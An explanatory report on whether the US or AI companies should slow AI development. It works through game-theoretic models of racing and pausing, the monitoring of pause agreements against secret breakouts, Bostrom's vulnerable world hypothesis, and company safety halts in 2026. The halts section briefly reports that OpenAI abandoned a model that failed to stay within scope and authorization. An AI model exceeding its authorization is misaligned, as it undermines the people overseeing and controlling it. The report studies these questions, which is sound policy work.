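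Qian thinks Americans make the worst case look more likely by listing Chinese strengths that would matter little during a slowdown. One is talent. Some prominent researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Another is electricity. China generates about twice as much as the United States, and cheap power helps it run less efficient chips, but power can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks.

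### Whose options are in the total

The example includes only the disasters that the leading state fears. To Beijing, the danger looks like American domination. Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China Before It Closes* (2026) cites Chinese commentators who think that the American companies calling for a slowdown and the American officials rejecting one both want to contain China.

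Suppose a third country fears domination by the leader as much as by the rival, and that the leader has a 10% chance of dominating it after racing but only 2% after slowing down. The third country's total risk is then 40% if the leader races or slows alone, but 22% if both powers slow, so it should want the leader to slow down if there is any chance that the rival will follow. The leader itself should slow down only if that chance, q, is above 44%. Kumari worries that countries outside the contest will have to live within systems shaped by decisions they did not make, and the example suggests that they might have decided differently.

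Protecting a government's options can also reduce those of companies in the same country. In July 2026 the White House was reportedly considering adding Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would cut off American access to their models without a licence, according to GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026). This could preserve the government's options in dealing with China. But *Cui Bono* reports that a letter on behalf of 179 American start-ups had already described access to foreign open models as a matter of commercial survival.

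An option also has to be usable by whoever supposedly holds it. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, uses the term "retained option value" for the practical scope to change course after committing resources. It argues that an advisory panel cannot correct anything if its findings never reach the people who control contracts or deployment. By this standard, a small state that is legally free to change its AI supplier has little option value if its ministries can no longer work without their current one.

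### Options to do grave harm

A single decision-maker never loses by having another option, because they can decline to use it. This isn't true when many people have the option and any one of them can harm the rest. As with separate AI projects, the total risk grows with the number of holders. If each holder independently has a one-in-a-million chance of using the option to cause a disaster, the chance that at least one does so is about 1% with 10,000 holders and 63% with a million. Giving the option to so many people would be a terrible idea even though almost all of them would use it responsibly.

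Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because nobody can un-invent a technology.

Bostrom illustrates this by imagining that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments might close physics departments and confiscate batteries, but somebody would still work out the method and use it. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. He thinks people were lucky that nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make.

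His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably prevent individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems when vital national security interests are involved.
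- People's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The hypothesis is most awkward for supporters of open weights, because each copy of a dangerous model gives another holder the option to do grave harm. But some of the remedies are dangerous too. Bostrom thinks a general ability to deal with such inventions would require real-time surveillance of the whole world. Whoever ran that surveillance would also gain an option to do grave harm, so anyone who fears power being captured could reasonably regard it as a second black ball.

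Bostrom also suggests narrower measures that would protect against some black balls. For example, governments could have a few closely monitored providers make DNA to order, instead of letting anybody buy a machine that makes it. A developer that hosts a model without publishing its weights does something similar.

Restricting access can also hurt defenders. Townhall's opinion article *America Won't Win the AI Race by Closing Itself Off* (2026) describes how Hugging Face's security team had to process more than 17,000 attacker events after a cyberattack. A closed model's safeguards blocked the task, so the team used an open model and reconstructed the intrusion within hours. This is a good argument for giving defenders capable models, though a developer could also do that by relaxing its safeguards for trusted security teams. In Bostrom's terms, a period of vulnerability ends once people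 can afford adequate protection. Wide access is therefore easier to justify where it speeds up protection at least as much as attack.

### How the strategies interfere with one another

Governments may struggle to combine the five strategies because some undermine others, sometimes in ways that are easy to miss. An obvious example is a joint project that bans outsiders from training large models, which limits what those outsiders can publish.

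#### Releases and the lead

An American company that publishes its best model also gives it to its Chinese rivals. Research by Georgia Tech, cited by Townhall, found that open models reach about 90% of closed models' performance when released. They can close the remaining gap within about 13 weeks, down from 27 weeks a year earlier, and more American releases would probably shorten that time further. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, the leading American laboratories do not publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation.

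Companies want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security threats, including distillation. The institute proposes granting it if they publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators have assessed the risks. This would meet some of the demands of people who want pacing, a lead or open weights. But the models would have to be good enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish and of little use to anyone copying the company's technology. The institute accepts that few models may meet all three conditions.

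#### Export controls and agreement

In November Amodei again called for coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Controls may widen the American lead but also make China less willing to slow down. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecommunications analyst quoted by Sputnik, sees the companies' talk of slowing down as pressure on China. He expects none of them to do so, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running".

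Suppose controls reduce the risk of domination by 3 points in every row of the example, but also reduce the chance that the rival follows from 50% to 40%. Without controls, slowing carries an average risk of 29%, slightly better than 30% for racing. With controls, racing carries 27% and slowing 27.8%. The controls make the leader safer overall, but change its best choice from slowing to racing. If Anthropic is right that China negotiates more seriously with a country that is well ahead, the chance that the rival follows would rise instead, and slowing would remain the better choice.

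Export controls may also have encouraged open releases. GZERO Media explains that Chinese companies, short of the best chips, had to build cheaper models, and that publishing them attracts developers around the world who improve them. The writers from Andreessen Horowitz blame American regulators for American companies no longer publishing their models. Both explanations could be right, since GZERO's is about Chinese companies.

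#### Pauses and open models

80,000 Hours notes that most Chinese AI companies publish their best models, so anyone can soon use what they develop. In July 2026, Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* suggested that a Chinese equivalent of Anthropic's Claude Mythos might be "around the corner", although many people had expected it to take months or more than a year.

If American companies stopped at their current level, open models could reach that level during the pause, and users could use them to avoid the safeguards on closed models. If open models started seven months behind and the pause lasted a year, open developers working at their usual pace would end the year five months ahead. At half that pace they would be one month behind, and at a quarter of it, four months behind.

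The method of slowing down matters too. ChinaTalk points out that each step up in capability requires several times more compute, so giving up a large share of compute shortens a lead less than one might expect. If a sixteenfold compute advantage gives American companies a 13-month lead, giving up half their compute would shorten that lead by only about three months, to just under 10.

One company can face a similar conflict. Amodei wants Anthropic to set an example that other companies feel pressure to follow. He thinks this works best if Anthropic leads, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

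### The factual questions that remain

Once people have stated their baselines, they can argue about narrower questions, such as whether coming first is decisive. The answer affects the whole domination column. In Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner thinks automated factories could plausibly make the leader's economy grow by tens of per cent a year, and he expects it to be far larger than its rivals' within a decade. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* argues that AI has no single threshold that would give anyone a decisive advantage.

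The economist Jason Furman takes a position between the two in Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026). He suggests that the best models may be like ever-faster cars, in that most people gain nothing from a car that can go 500 miles an hour. But he makes an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage, where the second-best model may not work at all. If he is right, a short lead would matter little to most of the economy but could still matter a great deal in a conflict.

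How much the United States would lose by slowing alone depends largely on how far Chinese progress relies on American models. *America First* suggests measuring what proportion of each foreign release derives from the public capabilities of American models. Researchers would also need to measure how much safety improves with extra time to know whether slowing together halves the risk of losing control.

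The most useful evidence on open weights would show how much misuse a release enables beyond what existing models already allow, and how quickly defenders can respond. It is much harder to measure whether releases make it more difficult for a small group to capture power, because nobody can observe the attempts that a release discouraged.

No measurement can show how much worse domination is than loss of control, or whose losses should count. But people who agreed on those values would still need to estimate how likely a rival is to slow down too. In the original example, slowing raises the total risk by 2.6 points if that probability is 30%, and lowers it by 2.8 points if it is 60%.

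## What models of rivalry predict when one side slows

A state that slows down has to guess whether its rival will follow. The rival's choice depends on what it would gain by racing instead, which game theorists try to work out from each side's payoffs. In 2026 several of them published models of AI rivalry whose conclusions seem to conflict. Tan finds that even a risk of extinction does not deter a race, while others find that self-interest alone can lead rivals to hold back, and a small game shows how both can be right.

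### Two equal players

Suppose two equally matched states each choose whether to race or pause. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −C to each state. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, it wins unless a catastrophe happens first. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if anyone races and zero if both pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses the 15% figure, based on a review of surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of disaster.

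The table shows what one state can expect from each choice.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.5 | −0.15C |
| Race | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

If the rival pauses, racing is better only when 0.85 − 0.15C is more than 0.5, that is, when C is below 2.33. If the rival races, the state faces the same 15% danger whether it races or pauses, so 0.15C cancels out of the comparison and racing is better by 0.425, however bad the catastrophe would be.

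When C is below 2.33, each state therefore races whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma. When C is above 2.33, each state does best by doing what the other does, so a joint pause and a joint race are both stable. The outcome then depends on what each expects the other to do.

The size of the catastrophe still matters to a state that is unsure about its rival. If the rival pauses with probability q, pausing is the better choice when

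q > 0.425 / (0.15C + 0.075)

With C at 3, the state should pause only if it is at least 81% confident that the rival will pause too. With C at 10, 27% confidence is enough.

Earlier models had already produced both situations. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) showed how competing teams might neglect safety to get ahead. According to Roussel and colleagues, that model did not let a catastrophe count for more than the prize, which in the small game would keep C too low for a stable pause. By Tan's account, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), writing for the research organisation RAND, found that mutual restraint becomes stable once the risk outweighs the advantage of moving first.

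In the small game, if both states pause, there is still a winner and no danger. This favours pausing by assuming that the extra time is enough to make AI safe, which advocates and critics of a pause dispute.

### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter

Tan considers two players who could each deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I and gains a system worth V if it turns out safe, which happens with probability π. The other player receives a share S of that value. If the system is unsafe, both lose D. The expected payoffs are

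leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player deploys as soon as leading is better than following. The loss D is the same in both cases, so it cancels, and the player deploys once V exceeds I / [(1 − 2S)π].

Suppose the winner takes everything, the system has an 85% chance of being safe, deployment costs 1 and a catastrophe causes a loss of 20. Each player will deploy once the system is worth about 1.2. A player who compared deploying with nobody deploying would wait until it was worth 4.7, when the expected gain would outweigh the danger. Tan calls the range between the two values the "suicide region". If the catastrophe caused a loss of 200 instead, the second value would rise to 36.5, but players would still deploy at 1.2. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the region without delaying deployment. Tan also doubts that a limited disaster would slow the race, unless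 it led governments to change what the players stand to gain or lose.

The result depends on what a player expects if it holds back. In Tan's model, a player who does not lead must follow a rival that has already deployed, so the players never compare deploying with both of them waiting. Tan explains that Abraham, Kavner and Moon study the choice before a race begins, whereas he studies a race already under way, with the rival's acceleration as the default. His result matches the right-hand column of the small game. It describes a state that is certain its rival won't stop, but it can't show that this belief is correct.

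Tan also considers a player who thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's. The risk of catastrophe then affects the decision again, but it pushes the player towards deploying. In the same example, suppose a player gives its own system an 85% chance of being safe and its rival's 80%. Letting the rival deploy first adds 5 percentage points of danger, an expected loss of 0.05 × 20, or 1. This equals the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy even a worthless system to keep the rival from going first. Tan finds this reasoning in the statements of Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk. If each side believes its own system is safer, more fear of AI makes both hurry.

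Tan's remedies change the payoffs. Players could agree to share the prize, and in the example the follower would need about 43% of its value to close the suicide region. Forethought's plan to give equity to countries outside a joint project works similarly. Alternatively, a developer could post a bond and forfeit it if it deployed without independent safety certification. The bond would have to be twice each player's loss from the catastrophe, which Tan admits nobody could afford, though a smaller one would still delay deployment somewhat.

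### When slowing pays even against a racer

The calculation so far assumes that a second racer adds no risk. Suppose instead that a second project brings another chance of an accident, raising the risk from 15% to 25%. A state that races against a racer then expects 0.375 − 0.25C, while one that pauses still expects −0.15C. C no longer cancels, and pausing is better when C is above 3.75.

| Cost of catastrophe, C | What is stable |
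|---|---|
| Below 2.33 | Only racing |
| 2.33 to 3.75 | A joint race or a joint pause |
| Above 3.75 | Only pausing |

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds three similar regions in a much more detailed model of two firms. At every moment, each firm can choose any speed from a complete stop to full speed. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of full speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that limit, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen at any time. Racing firms always go at full speed, while pacing firms keep level with safety research.

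A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability advances at full speed and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. The effective hazard λ is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing exactly as attractive as it is under the actual, possibly rising, rate. Permanent racing is stable when

λ ≤ (1 − g)α

and pacing is stable when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The factor 1 − g is the extra speed that a firm gains by racing. If both firms race, each gains α from its own progress and loses β from its rival's, for a net gain of α − β. When the danger is smaller than this net gain, both firms prefer racing together to pacing together. A firm that slows while its rival races gives up the full α. When the danger is greater than α, a leader does better to slow for a while even if its rival never does.

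Suppose, as an invented example, that α is 30% a year, β is 20%, and safety research advances at half of full speed. Racing is then the only stable outcome if the effective hazard is below 5% a year, and permanent racing is no longer stable above 15%. Between those values, either racing or pacing can happen. If safety research advanced at 80% of full speed, the limits would fall to 2% and 6%, because firms would give up less growth by pacing. Spending on safety research can therefore encourage restraint as well as make AI safer.

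The catastrophe matters here because the danger depends on the most capable firm. A leader that slows down removes the danger until its rival catches up. In Tan's model, the catastrophe cancels out because the rival deploys at once and brings the same danger.

In the pacing that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the firm behind keeps racing and both firms hold back only once it has drawn level, so the leader gives up its whole lead. If capability is already far beyond what safety research can handle, the leader may prefer to race forever, since waiting for safety to catch up would mean years of lost growth and continued danger. This is a reason to start pacing early, before the gap between capability and safety becomes too wide.

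Fudenberg and Koh treat the speed of safety research as fixed, whatever the firms spend or learn. They also assume that firms care about disaster only because it would end their profits, and note that firms which also cared about the harm to society would restrain themselves more readily. They think their results might apply to the United States and China, but governments have aims other than profit. In the middle region, their theory cannot predict which of the two stable outcomes will happen.

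### When one state is ahead

Roussel and colleagues add another reason why pausing can reduce danger. In their model, a state that pauses can still beat one that races, and the risk of catastrophe depends on how careful the winner was. It is 15% if the winner raced and zero if the winner paused. A state that pauses against a racer therefore keeps some chance of a safe victory. They also let one state start ahead, and find four "strategic worlds":

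- In Safe Harmony, both states pause.
- In Preemption, both race.
- In Trust, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable.
- In Subversion, the leading state pauses and the one behind races to overtake it.

The table applies their formulas to a winner-take-all contest with little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. In the right-hand column, the leading state has an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

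| World | Equal states | One state well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
| Trust | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | Does not occur | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

For equal states, a joint pause becomes stable at 1.6 instead of the small game's 2.33, because a lone racer now wins only 82% of the time if no catastrophe occurs. But equal states must fear catastrophe much more before both will pause whatever the other does. A clear lead makes Safe Harmony easier to reach, because the leader risks less by pausing and the state behind knows that racing would probably fail.

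Supporters of a lead worry most that slowing down will result in subversion, where the state behind exploits the leader's caution. This happens when C is 2, but the leader still does better by pausing than by racing, because it would probably win anyway and can avoid causing the catastrophe itself.

Sharing the prize helps in this model too. If the loser gets 30% as much as the winner, a joint pause between equal states becomes stable at 0.8, and above 5.9 both pause regardless. More uncertainty about what superintelligence requires also favours pausing, because a sprint is then less likely to decide the contest.

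Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly perceive a high C. They cite expert warnings, opinion polls, the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and the safety institutes that governments founded around that time. This evidence shows growing concern, but it doesn't show that any government thinks losing control would be several times as bad as winning would be good. The model also assumes that both states put the same value on C and choose only once. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven contributors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

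### Whether rivals should see each other's progress

According to Roussel and colleagues, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that teams which know too much about each other's progress are more likely to cause a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes pacing harder. The results differ because the teams in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2016 model choose once and cannot respond to their rivals. A team that learns it is only slightly behind has a reason to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that sees its rival speed up can do the same, and this prospect discourages both firms from speeding up.

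Suppose each firm sees only what its rival has deployed, and deployment comes some time after development. A firm that stops pacing can then build a lead before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead after the rival responds. When the risk of disaster is low, firms race whether or not they can see each other's progress. When the risk is high enough, pacing is stable however long the delay. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing is stable only if the delay is short enough.

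In the invented example above, suppose the hazard is constant once firms pass the safety limit, and firms discount future profits by 15% a year. With a hazard of 6% a year, pacing is stable if firms discover a rival's hidden progress within about one year. With a hazard of 10%, they can take nearly six years. These periods are long partly because profits in the example respond slowly to capability, so they are a poor guide to how quickly a real laboratory would need to discover a rival's progress.

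Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay. The outside evaluators Amodei proposes could therefore both check safety and reassure competitors that a company was not secretly speeding up. To provide that reassurance, they would have to report what they saw to those competitors or to someone the competitors trusted.

Tan is less optimistic about transparency near the end of a race. The leader has time to be careful if monitoring shows that a rival is years from AGI, but a player who learns that a rival is about to succeed may deploy an unsafe system in desperation. He therefore recommends combining monitoring with a promise to share the prize, so that coming second is less frightening.

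### How long a halted leader stays ahead

A lead of six months might seem to allow a six-month pause. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, explains why it could allow a longer one. A follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, by which it picks up what the leader has already discovered. Diffusion is fast when the gap is wide but slows as the follower runs out of things to copy. If a is the speed of the follower's own research, G the gap when the leader halts, and δ the fraction of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month, the follower catches up after

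(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months

The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are assumptions that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project. He uses them to calculate that diffusion supplies about 81% of the follower's initial progress. In a simplified version with steady research speeds, the follower closes 69% of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six. A follower that relied on its own research would catch up much sooner, and would need only 4.4 months if it also had as much compute as the leader.

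Halving diffusion lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens it to 13.3. Stopping rivals from copying may therefore delay them more than restricting their chips, though the two measures differ in difficulty and expense.

Gan also simulates the leader slowing down while the follower races, in a scenario where the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both race. The result depends heavily on whether the danger ends when the first country reaches AI that surpasses top experts in every field. The danger might end then if, for example, that country could make the other's AI safe. If it could not, the other country's development would remain dangerous.

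| What the leader does | Catastrophe if the first arrival ends the danger | Catastrophe if both countries finish |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and works on safety | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and uses all compute for customers | 71% | 96% |
| Develops slowly throughout, with 5% of compute for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
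| Keeps its own monthly risk below a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Does research only with models from some months earlier | 87% | 97% |

Under the more favourable assumption, a one-year pause by both countries would leave a 27% chance of catastrophe, and a one-year pause by the leader alone would reduce the risk almost as much. But the leader would restart with no lead, so a longer pause alone would let the follower overtake. A joint 24-month pause would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 7%, but if the danger continues until both countries have finished, the chance after the same pause would be 79%.

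The last two rows count against some pacing proposals. A ceiling on monthly risk makes the leader's own development safer, and so does a delay before using new models for research, which resembles Amodei's speed limit. But both delay the leader mainly in the last and most dangerous stage, so the follower catches up and two very capable and dangerous programmes run at the same time. A rule that works well for one country can therefore increase the total danger if its rival ignores it. A pause at the beginning, by contrast, delays the leader by a year while capability is still relatively low.

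### Why an agreement gets harder to keep

If both countries pause, the capability gap between them stays the same, but in Gan's model their compute keeps doubling every six months. A country that secretly resumes development in the second year therefore has more compute than it would have had in the first, and can make the same progress in less time. This leaves the other country less time to find out and respond.

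Gan puts this into a game with four payoffs. Each country gets 2.5 from a joint pause before paying for monitoring, 3.2 from a successful breakout, 1.0 from an open race, and 0.6 from waiting while its rival advances. If inspectors catch a breakout in time, the other country restarts and both end up in an open race. A country that breaks out therefore gambles between 3.2 and 1.0. The gamble is no better than the 2.5 from complying if the chance of getting caught in time is at least 32%, since

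0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5

The less time inspectors have, the more intensively they must monitor to reach that 32%. Gan measures monitoring intensity as the average number of times a month inspectors would detect a continuing breakout. Each country's payoff is 1.5 higher under a joint pause than in a race. Monitoring lowers that payoff by 27 for each expected detection per month, so neither country will accept more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, detections a month.

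| Months into the pause | Time a secret programme needs to catch up | Detections a month needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.032 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 |

The requirement passes 0.056 in month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months. After that, monitoring strong enough to deter a breakout would cost more than the pause is worth to either country. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would be supportable until month 31.8. Gan assumes a 36-month pause, so by then the scheduled restart would come before a breakout could succeed. The game would no longer apply, and the agreement would not collapse. If monitoring cost twice as much, neither country would agree to the pause.

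The limit would fall to month 10.9 if the leader needed two months to restart its programme after a warning, or if compute doubled every three months instead of six. It would rise to month 25.5 if both countries also had to do the same amount of safety research and inspectors could verify it, because the pause would then be safer and therefore worth more to both.

A 32% chance of catching a breakout is enough only because it deters countries from trying. A country that tried anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Keeping its chance of success below 10% would take six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, which is more than three times what either country would accept.

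Gan chose the national payoffs and monitoring costs as illustrations and took the main features of the follower from the AI Futures Project, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. When he replaces the risks in the game with those of his own scenario, the agreement is supportable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Racing is so deadly at the start that the leader would rather wait than respond to a breakout, so its threat to restart is not credible. If he instead assumes that a single country racing at full speed would face a 25% chance of catastrophe rather than 75%, the agreement barely survives the first few days at the original monitoring cost.

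He also assumes that overtaking a paused rival is decisive by itself. But in his simulation, a follower that breaks out at the start overtakes the leader and still reaches the final milestone second, because the leader restarts with far more research capacity. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain little by breaking out. The dates are less robust than the general point that, as long as compute grows and nothing else changes, a frozen gap in capability takes less and less time to close.

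### What this means for Plan A

The AI Futures Project has proposed a much longer pause, which it calls Plan A. As Gan describes it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would pause in 2035, when AI matched top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each country would declare its compute, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Training would happen only in audited clusters, and research would be transparent.

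A five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's main example, so the arrangements for 2035 might not be good enough for 2039. This does not show that Plan A would fail, because it would begin at a different level of capability, after six years of cooperation, and its inspections might be much cheaper or more effective than Gan assumes.

The two countries might also be more alike by then, especially if they had shared their research. This would remove much of the time that a follower now needs to catch up. Between equals, a country that breaks out is ahead immediately, so Gan asks how long it would take to build a decisive lead. Suppose that takes 12 months at the start of the pause. His formula for equal countries, with compute still doubling every six months, gives

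time to respond = 17.3 × ln(1 + 2^(−d/12)) months

where d is the number of months since the pause began. After four years, the result is about one month. Monitoring would have to cost roughly 15% of what he assumes for the agreement to remain supportable.

The obvious remedy is to limit compute as well as capability. In Gan's model, the time to respond shrinks only because research capacity grows, so it would stay the same if both countries stopped adding chips. They would have to forgo the other uses of the additional chips, or keep them in monitored facilities, as MIRI's draft treaty requires. Better algorithms could still shorten the response time.

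Governments unwilling to limit compute could tighten inspections each year, prepare to restart more quickly, or agree on a shorter pause and renew it only if monitoring had improved. Gan does not model repeated renewals, but he notes that they could make cooperation easier because a country that cheated would also lose the benefits of later agreements.

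## What rivals have done when one side slowed

In most of these models, whether a side gains by slowing down depends on how its rival responds. There are few real responses to study because no state has held back its own AI industry for long without a matching commitment from others. Companies have stopped parts of their work for weeks at a time, mostly in the second half of 2026, and governments have stated their views on slowing down. This is weak evidence about whether rivals follow, ignore or exploit a slowdown, but somewhat better evidence about whether leading developers and states give up any of their lead to be more cautious.

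### Early restraint and the 2023 letter

Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic could have released a model just before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, but waited because it wasn't sure it wanted to start a race. OpenAI's launch started one anyway, and Amodei thinks the wait had real commercial consequences for Anthropic. The episode is some evidence that one developer's restraint doesn't prevent a race, but weak evidence that rivals exploit restraint, because OpenAI may not have known about Anthropic's decision.

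Anthropic's second place also turned out to be temporary. Its stock market debut in November 2026 broke records, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. But the chatbot market is a much smaller prize than superintelligence, and Anthropic's recovery will hardly reassure someone who expects the first company to reach superintelligence to take everything.

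In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No leading developer did so, and Elon Musk, who signed the letter, founded the AI company xAI a few months later. Because the letter asked all developers to stop together, the response to it doesn't show how rivals react when one developer stops alone.

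In November 2026, OpenAI published measurements of how well each of its models predicts text after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 did little better than GPT-4, although it came out almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer. A moratorium that limited only pretraining would therefore have slowed OpenAI very little. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the small gain is an artefact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

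### A promise that came to depend on being ahead

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, sets out safeguards that the company must have in place as its models reach certain levels of capability and risk. Amodei says that other companies did the same within a few months. They were copying a plan for future restraint, which required little sacrifice at the time.

Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, but in February 2026 it made such a pause depend on having a significant lead over its competitors. If every developer adopted this condition, at most one of them would ever have to pause, and none would while the leading companies were close together. Amodei himself says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

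A supporter of the change could answer that when rivals are close behind, a company protects nobody by stopping, because the rivals will build the same system. Aschenbrenner makes the same argument about states. The change also means that Anthropic's most specific promise to act alone lasted less than three years.

### OpenAI's two halts

OpenAI's first halt followed the July breach of Hugging Face. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning on models it intended to release, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Standart. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results.) OpenAI used the time to improve security, isolation and monitoring, then released GPT-6 Astra in early September. It said it was ready to slow down again if it could not guarantee enough control.

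In a second, broader halt, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had restarted training by 17 November, after cutting the models off from the internet. The halt therefore lasted less than eleven weeks.

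In late September OpenAI also abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra, which fell short of the company's standard for "staying within scope and authorization". The price comparison in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* suggests that customers could still buy the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a worse product, so a company that cared only about its customers might have made the same decision.

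Anthropic kept releasing models in the meantime. OpenAI's September launch competed with Claude Fable 5.1 and its November launch with Claude Fable 5.2, so Anthropic released a new version between the two. That looks more like ignoring the halt than exploiting it, since OpenAI went from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2 in about the same time.

OpenAI says the September halt had a "real competitive cost", but any lost ground was not obvious by November. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on a test of multi-step professional work, at 5% of the cost. The company chose the comparison, and it might have been further ahead without the halt. But no rival took over the market while OpenAI worked on security.

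The halt did not lead to a less capable model either. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public model that OpenAI rates "high" for its ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). In response, the company expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters. The pretraining measurements also include a stronger model that OpenAI has not released.

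### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model from November to January. This delay is more useful evidence about caution because, according to Amodei, it came from a higher standard of safety and not from an incident or a credible fear of one. Global News reports that Anthropic also pushed back the full internal deployment of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones.

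Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, describes how the company used the time. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and it is now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. It set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These are Anthropic's own figures, and the number of issues is a poor guide to how serious they were.

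Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial". He estimates that Chinese models are six to 12 months behind American ones, so six weeks is roughly 12% to 23% of that lead. If the nearest American competitor is three months behind, six weeks is nearly half the lead. The true loss is probably smaller, because other research continued. But METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, so each week of delay loses more progress.

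OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra during this delay, but probably not in response to it. Anthropic did not announce the delay until 30 November, almost two weeks after the release. If OpenAI timed the release with Anthropic in mind, a more plausible reason is Anthropic's stock market debut, which Bloomberg notes came days later.

| What the company held back | How long | Status at the end of November 2026 | What a competitor did |
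|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models for release | Two weeks | Over | Anthropic had Fable 5.1 on the market by early September |
| OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | Less than 11 weeks | Over | Anthropic brought out Fable 5.2 between early September and mid-November |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently | GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it after nearly two months | The same |
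| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Continuing until January or later | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Anthropic: use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model | Newly adopted, on an experimental basis | Too early to tell |

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone. The gap suggests how much more a company might do if its rivals had to do the same. Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time. Global News interprets the gap as a sign of investor pressure. That may be right, although Anthropic's shares rose about 10% on the day it announced the delay and the wait. This is only weak evidence that investors tolerate caution, because shares can move for many reasons in a single day.

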